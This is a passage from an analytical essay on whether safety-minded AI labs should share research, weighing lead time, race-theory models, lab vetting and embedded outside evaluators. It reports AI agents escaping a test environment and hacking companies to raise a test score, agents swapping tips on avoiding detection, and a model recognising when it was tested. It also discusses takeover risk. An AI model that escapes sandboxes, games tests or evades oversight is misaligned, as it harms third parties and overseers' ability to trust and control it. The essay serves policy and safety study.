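The outside lab reaches the critical level at month 30 whether or not the careful labs share, so sharing doesn't add any time before then. It lets the careful labs reach that level 4 months sooner, which adds 4 months to their lead.

Even this requires the outside lab to gain nothing from the exchange. Sematech tried to keep its results from outsiders and mostly gave up. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any tools developed with its help, and only members could license its knowledge for the first two years. Non-members and the equipment makers objected fiercely. The consortium suspended the ban on sales in late 1991 and also dropped the exclusive licences. Members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else, a shorter lead than the consortium had planned.

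### Whether labs would spend the lead on caution

Reaching month 20 first makes the outcome safer only if the careful labs then stop or slow down, and use the next months to test their systems and fix the problems they find. They could instead release a better product and start on the next one.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this choice. Let $v$ be the value of a month of safety work during the lead, compared with the value of an ordinary month before the critical level. Let $s$ be the share of the extra lead that the labs really spend on safety. In the example, sharing costs 4 ordinary months and adds $4s$ months of safety work, so it helps only if

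$$4sv > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad v > \frac{1}{s}$$

If the labs spend all of the extra lead on safety, a month of safety work only has to be worth more than an ordinary month. If they spend half of the extra lead that way, it has to be worth more than twice as much, and if they spend a quarter, more than four times as much. Only the extra months count, so a lab that would do three months of testing no matter how large its lead would spend none of them on safety. The world would then lose 4 months from sharing and get nothing in return.

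A longer lead makes it easier for a lab to be cautious. A lab that stops for five months is still five months ahead if it had a 10-month lead, but only one month ahead if it had a six-month lead. A long lead over every serious rival should also ease the competitive pressure that, according to OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), can cause companies to do too little safety work. Brundage made the same argument in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a single international project so far ahead that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

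Labs do sometimes pause their work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that developers might have to pace their progress so that society had time to adapt. This shows that a leading lab will pause after a serious accident, but it isn't evidence that one would give up several months of its lead when nothing had visibly gone wrong, as the proposal requires.

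The people who have planned for this situation in most detail are not optimistic. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* sets out a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The planners assume that even these leaders would lean towards pressing on and accept a large risk to win. They expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the one in the plan, and to push capabilities past the points where they ought to stop.

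A lab would also have to know how long its lead was. The careful labs in the example cannot see that the outside lab is at month 30. Even published estimates of how far open-weight models trail differ by months, and a closed competitor may not show its best model to anyone. A lab with a 10-month lead might believe it had only four months, and so pause for two.

Since the two careful labs reach month 20 together, they would also need to agree to pause. *Stopping dangerous AI ideal lab behavior* treats how much labs slow down near the end as depending on both the safety-conscious labs' lead and coordination among the leading labs.

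### Whether a late month is worth more than an early one

Even if the labs spend all of the extra lead on safety, sharing helps only if a month of safety work on near-critical systems is worth more than a month of it done earlier.

The main argument that time is worth more late in AI development is that researchers can then study the systems they are worried about. A weak model may be unable to deceive its testers or break out of a test environment, so tests on it cannot show whether a stronger one would try. *Slowing AI* adds that people at that stage will have a clearer idea of what the critical systems look like, and therefore which safety problems matter. They will also take the risks more seriously, and labs will have a system to apply the safety measures to.

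Near-critical systems can also do some of the safety research. If they made each safety researcher three times as productive, a month of lead would yield as much safety research as three ordinary months, and the labs would need to spend only a little more than a third of the extra lead on safety for a net gain in safety. The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* uses this reasoning to argue for pausing late, when AI systems can automate both capabilities and safety research, because a company that slows down later gets more help from them. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* similarly advises Magma, an imaginary developer whose only aim is to reduce the largest risks, to scale up aggressively at first and put its safety resources into preparing for later.

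The argument against is that everyone, including governments and independent researchers, can use the months before the critical level, but only the labs that have the systems can use the months of lead. *Slowing AI* lists several benefits of time that have little to do with access to a strong model, such as passing laws, training new safety researchers and changing the minds of people in governments and labs. Ten months of lead at two companies doesn't help a parliament that needs two years to pass a law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the general point in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings.

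Kokotajlo and five co-authors propose nearly the opposite of private sharing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes their plan as a verified deal between the United States and China to slow progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. Developers would publish their architectures and training methods, and several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability, so that no project could build an overwhelming lead. The disagreement arises partly because Kokotajlo values an early month much more than a supporter of private sharing can.

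Sharing gives up late months as well as early ones, because a speed-up of 1.2 shortens every stage of the work by a sixth. Progress that would have filled the final 6 months before the critical level now takes 5. So the careful labs gain 4 months of lead but lose one month with systems that are close to critical and already useful for safety research, which leaves a net gain of 3 months with such systems.

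More help from AI may not speed up the work either. People have to check what the systems produce, since a system with bad aims might do safety research badly on purpose. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that the bottleneck near the end will be how quickly humans can understand the results, and that smarter systems would not remove it. If this is right, there is a limit to how much a late month is worth, and the threefold figure may be too high for the research that matters most. Working with near-critical systems is also risky, and the same document acknowledges that pausing late brings some danger of losing control before the pause.

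Brundage objected to the timing of a speed-up. He wanted developers to secure their data centres and agree on a safety plan before they pooled insights into capabilities, because otherwise reckless competitors would probably steal the resulting advances. On this view, labs need the early months for the slow preparatory work that makes the later months useful. A group that starts sharing today would have less time for that work, and might reach month 20 with a long lead but no clear idea how to use it.

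Both sides can agree that a month when AI is close to the critical level is worth more than a month today, provided a lab is ready to use it. *Slowing AI* takes roughly this view but says the size of the difference is unclear. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when safety research depends heavily on studying strong systems, and weakest when the main shortages are of laws, trained people and ideas that take years to develop.

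### How much safety a longer lead can buy

Four more months might not be enough to change the outcome. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted plans for dealing with AI systems that have bad aims by how much time they allow for safety work. With strong international cooperation there might be ten years, and he put the risk of an AI takeover in that case at 7 percent. With help from the US government there might be one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have 2 to 9 months. If nobody makes much of an effort, he put the risk at 75 percent. Extending the careful labs' lead from 6 months to 10 would put them just past the top of the company-only range, but still short of what he hoped a government could secure. His estimates also reflect how hard each group would try, so they don't isolate the effect of four extra months.

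*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* says that in the company-only case, the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by AI systems with bad aims, even if the company follows the plan. It also advises against using up the whole lead before handing work over to the AI systems, because those systems will need time to proceed safely too. In the example, perhaps 7 or 8 of the 10 months would be available for the pause.

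The outside lab still arrives in month 30. If the careful labs have by then found a way to make their systems safe that takes little time and money, they can give it to the outside lab, which has little reason to refuse. If the method takes a lot of either, a lab in a hurry will probably leave it out, and the careful labs will need a government to stop that lab or make it use the method.

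## What sharing does to the incentive to race

The example where the careful labs arrive in month 20 and the outside lab in month 30 assumes that sharing doesn't change how much care each lab takes. Real labs decide how much testing to do partly by looking at their rivals. If sharing leads the members or the outside lab to cut their safety work, the extra months of lead may be worth very little.

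A lab can share information about how capable it is, or it can share capability itself. If it sends a rival its scores on a common test, the rival revises its estimate of the gap between them but gains no capability. Sharing a training method makes the rival more capable, which changes the gap itself, and usually also lets the rival guess how capable the sender is.

Most research on these effects uses race models, formal models in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first. Researchers can use them to find out which assumptions lead to which results, but not to estimate how dangerous the real race is, because nobody has measured the models' inputs for real AI labs.

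### Why a close rival makes both labs less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

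A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $s$. To win, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The follower therefore stays back only if

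$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is larger than 1. The follower's safety level is $1-e$ times the leader's. With an enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% |
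| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |

When the gap is small, the follower can win by giving up only a little safety. The leader then has to cut its own safety until overtaking it is no longer worth the risk to the follower. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but neither can make it safer by slowing down alone.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In the other, no team knows even its own, which they thought was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

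| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance, where teams don't know even their own capability, is always the safest, but labs that test their models every week can hardly return to it. The practical choice is between each team knowing only its own capability and every team knowing them all. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, even a strong winner takes risks whenever another team is close behind. Public knowledge is therefore worse when teams are hostile and capability matters much more than cutting corners, but it can be better when teams are less hostile and capability matters less.

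Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with joint projects and common aims. In their model, when the leader has an advantage of 0.1, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5. They also suggested that teams might keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high, but noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. A sharing group would face this conflict immediately, because the exchange that makes its members friendlier also shows them how close their capabilities are.

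### When a small advantage does not decide the race

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a contest that involves luck. If $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the two sides' scores, the chance that side $i$ wins is

$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

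The number $m$ measures how decisive a small advantage is. At $m = 0$, each competitor is equally likely to win, and as $m$ grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote about states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

For two equally capable labs that know they are equal, the model has a simple solution. Each chooses a safety level of $2/(me)$, or 1 if that is larger than 1. An enmity of 0.5 gives:

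| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety chosen by each lab |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2 |

In the 2013 model, equally capable labs with any enmity between them would choose no safety at all. But if luck plays a large enough part in who wins, both can be completely safe, because cutting corners improves a lab's odds too little to justify the danger.

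Revealing capability has two opposing effects. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until the decisiveness parameter $m$ reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

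Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with Cold War episodes. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate knowledge might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was a close second in space, gave new priority to its delayed satellite project, and launched its first satellite four months later. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

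The atomic bomb is a more useful example because the race became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon, and the American programme sped up and became more secretive. If AI follows the same pattern, comparing capabilities may calm labs early on and alarm them near the critical level.

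It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is now. Labs can predict fairly well how a model will improve with more computing power, so a lab with more chips has a dependable advantage. But reasoning models surprised most of the field, and another surprise could put a different lab in front. In an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that top AI labs regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. This is weak evidence about the final stage of a race, since a lab risks less by sharing its results when the prize is still years away. They also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

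In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's safety also mattered, the overall risk rose, because each side benefited less from its own caution and so took less care. Two members of a sharing group could easily build critical systems within weeks of each other, and either system could cause a disaster.

### Labs that can watch each other and respond

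In these models, a lab chooses its safety level once, so it can't choose to slow down only if its rival does. This leaves out perhaps the best reason for labs to know about each other's progress.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their capabilities research at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. While the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

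Restraint can be stable under these conditions even though both firms care only about profit. In one equilibrium, a leader that has reached the limit of what is safe slows to the pace of safety research. The follower catches up, and both then keep to that pace. So a closing gap can lead both firms to be cautious, the opposite of the result in the 2013 model.

This works only if the danger is large enough compared with the profit from getting ahead. If the danger is small, the firms race. If it is in a middle range, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

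Secrecy makes restraint harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, a firm that breaks the pact can build up a lead before anyone notices, and the longer the delay, the more it gains. In the middle range of danger, restraint breaks down once this delay exceeds a certain length. Members of a sharing group would shorten the delay by showing each other their unreleased models, which would require them to exchange test results but not training methods.

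A little transparency may be worse than none, though. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. With moderate trust, faster news of a rival's decision at first means that firms lose less by waiting for the other to stop. If both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes stable again only when the news travels faster still. With very little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Members would therefore need to see enough, and soon enough, to react before a rival's head start mattered.

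### When a laggard gambles

None of this explains what a lab does when it is clearly losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival states that slowly learn how to use a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. A disaster lowers each side's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's utility by $e$, which again measures enmity.

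A simplified calculation shows how a laggard might reason. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance $w$ of winning and a chance $d$ of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses as before. Deploying is better for the laggard if

$$e > \frac{d}{w+d}$$

If the chance of disaster is 11 percent, a laggard whose technology gives it a 40 percent chance of winning will gamble whenever enmity is above 0.22. With only a 5 percent chance of winning, it will give up unless enmity is above 0.69. Better technology therefore makes the laggard much more willing to gamble. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

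A laggard that catches up can build the same system as before, but it understands the technology better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, this lowers the chance of disaster in each attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. The laggard also has a fair chance of winning without taking the larger risk. Catching up therefore lowers the shared risk when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. It raises the risk when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, because a lab that had been sitting out the race now joins it.

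This argument for transferring capability differs from the argument about a longer lead. Helping a capable but frustrated lab might make it safer, but that result depends on sharing knowledge that makes a lab safer at any given level of capability. In the model, the same knowledge lets a state build stronger systems and better understand weaker ones. A method that halves the cost of training helps a lab build stronger systems but may not help it understand weaker ones. A laggard that received only that method might become capable enough to gamble without learning how to avoid the disaster.

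Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can raise the total risk by making both sides less cautious, much as some people drive faster when they wear a seat belt. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back. Above 20 percent, there is one in which the leader holds back as well, and if the laggard catches up, both use the safer version. A safety technique that cut the danger from 21 percent to 16 could therefore lead both sides to stop holding back and deploy their most powerful versions.

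Sharing safety findings with every lab can be risky, because a partial fix may persuade an outside lab to release a system it would otherwise have kept back. The risk disappears when the fix is good enough. It also doesn't arise if the lab was going to release its most powerful system anyway, which is more likely when enmity between labs is high. Stafford and colleagues concluded that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the danger substantially.

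### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth 2 pounds, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all earnings from the game. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

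The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time both when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, and the standardised difference between these groups was only 0.03. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This group differed from the other two by 0.32 to 0.34 standard deviations, a small to moderate difference.

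The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis done afterwards. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, that chance rose to about 65 percent when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being further behind made another Unsafe choice slightly less likely.

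The experiment also leaves out the most important feature of the models, which is that one competitor's disaster can harm its rivals and the rest of the world. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, it is some evidence that people match a competitor's recklessness even when the rules and the size of the danger stay the same. If staff at AI labs behave similarly, members of a sharing group should care at least as much about seeing each other's precautions as about seeing each other's scores.

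### Inside the group

An exchange of methods usually brings members closer together. Whether this makes them more careful depends on whether they still compete with each other.

In an invented example using the 2013 model, careful labs A and B have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and an outside lab has 0.7. Sharing raises A and B to 1.1 each. The enmity between competitors is 0.5, so the leader's safety is twice its capability advantage over its nearest competitor.

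| | Nearest competitor | Leader's advantage | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete, no sharing | B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A and B compete, and share | B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B act as one team, no sharing | Outside lab | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and B act as one team, and share | Outside lab | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Sharing research is the worst arrangement in the table if the labs keep competing and the best if they act as one team. Half of the improvement from 0.4 to 0.8 comes from ending the competition between A and B, which they could do without sharing any research.

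The drop to zero is exaggerated, because it assumes that the smallest advantage decides the race. If luck also played a part, equal members would choose the safety levels that Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives, which can range from complete safety to very little. Members can't do much about how decisive the race is, but they can reduce enmity, for example by owning shares in each other as Bostrom suggested, and find ways to notice sooner if another member speeds up.

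Sharing may also make a member less inclined to gamble if it would otherwise have fallen behind and become frustrated. This assumes the member was capable and hostile enough to gamble, which is odd to assume about a lab that the group admitted for being careful. But careful labs can become less careful when they are losing, and sharing might prevent that.

Better methods also free computing power, which a member can use for safety work or faster development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between safety and speed while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI causes a disaster depends on the number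 of firms. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they can then do more safety work while also developing faster.

When many firms compete, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competition among many firms can be so intense that they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if anyone succeeds. An exchange that kept a struggling third or fourth lab in the race could therefore do harm, even if that lab was careful. But in the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too.

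### Outside the group

In the 2013 model, a wider gap makes the outside lab less dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard is most dangerous at an intermediate gap, when it is losing but could still win by taking a large risk. It is least dangerous when it is far behind and has no realistic chance of winning, and it may also be fairly safe when it is level with the leader.

Sharing can therefore make an outside lab more or less likely to gamble, depending on how far behind it falls. A lab that was nearly level may start to gamble if it falls six months behind, but may give up if it falls three years behind. The leads in the earlier sections are all less than a year, so a well-funded outside lab would probably still have enough hope to keep trying. If its system is not yet near the critical level, it can't cause a catastrophe immediately, but it can drop its safety work to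 get there sooner. That would shorten the careful labs' lead and make the outside lab's system more dangerous when it reached that level.

Stafford and colleagues also ran their model with three players. The case most like a sharing group has two leaders level with each other and one laggard behind. This arrangement was the safest for some middle values of enmity and of the laggard's chance of winning. When both were high, a three-way tie was safer, and when either was low, one leader with two laggards was safest. So even within this one model, two careful labs in front are not always safer than one.

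How the outside lab reacts also depends on what it knows. If the group keeps its methods and progress secret, the outside lab may overestimate how far behind it is, as the US Air Force did, and rush unnecessarily. Publishing scores without methods would correct that mistake and might persuade a competitor with no chance of catching up to stop, but it could also provoke a capable one, as Sputnik did. The group can hardly tell outsiders nothing, because its members sell their models and a public announcement that rivals had joined forces would itself be alarming.

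The group could instead offer the outside lab some of its knowledge in return for restraint, a bargain that Stafford and Trager have analysed separately. An outside lab close enough to gamble would have the most to offer, but would also be the most dangerous recipient if it broke its promise.

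## Who counts as careful and what members must give in return

A sharing group has to decide which labs to trust before it shares anything, because it cannot take back a training method. A lab that is careful when it joins may later run short of money, change its leaders or fall behind a rival, and it will still know what the other members taught it.

Labs' own statements are little help in choosing members. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed him within days, as Sharma reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). They may all have been sincere, but a group that admitted every lab whose leader publicly supported caution would have excluded almost none of the frontier labs in the United States.

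A reputation for care is also worth money. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He sees this as a way to spread good habits, and he may well be right, but the recruiting advantage also gives every lab a reason to appear more careful than it is.

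People who have worked at several labs can compare them, but they may conclude that none is careful enough. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). If he is right, two obvious candidates for a sharing group would not qualify.

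### How a lab could pass without being careful

The easiest way to judge whether a lab is careful is to read its safety framework, which sets out the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will apply. But a lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Rodriguez noted in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that OpenAI added a provision in 2025 saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI set conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Even so, its caution now depends partly on the least careful of its competitors, the kind of lab that a sharing group is supposed to guard against.

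Labs also publish reports on the risks of their models. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Every sentence in a report could be true even if the lab left out its worst results.

Past conduct is harder to fake, but outsiders know only about incidents that become public. After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 hacking by its agents, researchers found that it had kept quiet about an earlier episode, according to Nolan. Agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips there on avoiding detection. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four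 firms*. No court has tested the allegation yet.

How soon a lab reported each incident, and whether its own staff or somebody else discovered it, would be a better measure of care than the number of incidents. Counting incidents would favour labs that rarely look for them or report them. It would also penalise Anthropic for having published several of its own.

Security standards measure how well a lab protects itself from theft, so a lab that meets them may still train reckless systems. A sharing group needs its members to be secure as well as cautious, since a thief who breaks into the least secure member gets everyone's methods. A lab could prepare for a security inspection by securing only the systems on the inspector's list. The group could instead hire attackers to try to steal a harmless planted file without warning the staff. That test would be harder to fool, although a pass would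 mean only that those attackers had failed.

Outside audits can mislead even when the lab is honest. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the tests proved little. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that competitors review each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them.

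### Evaluators inside the labs

To address these problems, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside a lab, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He committed Anthropic to the idea at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

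In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.

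OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise, but it fell short of that promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can see some unreleased models, training data and source code, but each has a limited task. METR, for example, is examining one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception.

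The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

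Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen them over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as good voluntary work but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

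It would be harsh to call OpenAI careless on this evidence, since four outside teams are now inside the company in a role none of them had there before. The case is more useful for showing a weakness in the test, because "employee-like access" had no agreed meaning when Altman promised it. Outsiders could see how much narrower the actual access was mainly because the assessors published their terms. A sharing group would have to define the access precisely before admitting anyone. It would also have to choose the evaluators itself, because Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

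### Discoveries in exchange for restraint

A group can also ask a recipient to give something up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, one state leads another by one or more discoveries. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which has some chance of producing a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that hurts both states. One discovery will eventually be transformative AI, but neither state knows which. The state that makes it first gains a fixed benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a fixed loss. The leader can also give the laggard any discovery it lacks.

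Ordinary discoveries bring in income as well. If the leader has made $K_1$ discoveries and the laggard has $K_2$, then in each period they earn

$$\text{leader: } \alpha(K_1 - K_2) + \frac{\alpha}{2}K_2 \qquad \text{laggard: } \frac{\alpha}{2}K_2$$

where $\alpha$ is the value of one discovery. They split the value of what both know, and the leader keeps the whole value of what only it knows.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader gains $\alpha$ from the new discovery and loses $\alpha/2$ on the old one, so each side's income rises by $\alpha/2$. The leader is also certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard saves the cost of research, and accidents are rarer because only one state is trying anything new. If the leader fails to hand over a discovery,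 or the laggard starts doing research, the pact ends for good and both go back to racing.

The threat of a race is what makes both sides keep their word, so the pact needs no court. A leader who keeps an old discovery earns $\alpha/2$ more from it in each period, but brings a rival back into the race. Paying the laggard to stay out would often fail. Without sharing, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. (Stafford and Trager also found some cases where payment works and sharing does not.)

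Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. In one example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each advance beyond the leader's current knowledge has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth -4. The laggard's chances of winning an open race follow from these numbers.

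| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the leader keep the pact? | Would the laggard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No | Yes |

At a gap of 1, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3, the leader will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its discoveries and accept the race. Both prefer the pact only at a gap of 2.

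Lower stakes can make agreement harder. If losing lowers a lab's payoff by only 1 instead of 4, the leader breaks the pact at every gap, because the threat of a race is too weak to deter it. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind stops doing research even if the leader shares nothing, so a large gap isn't always a problem.

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons today, and nine have done so.

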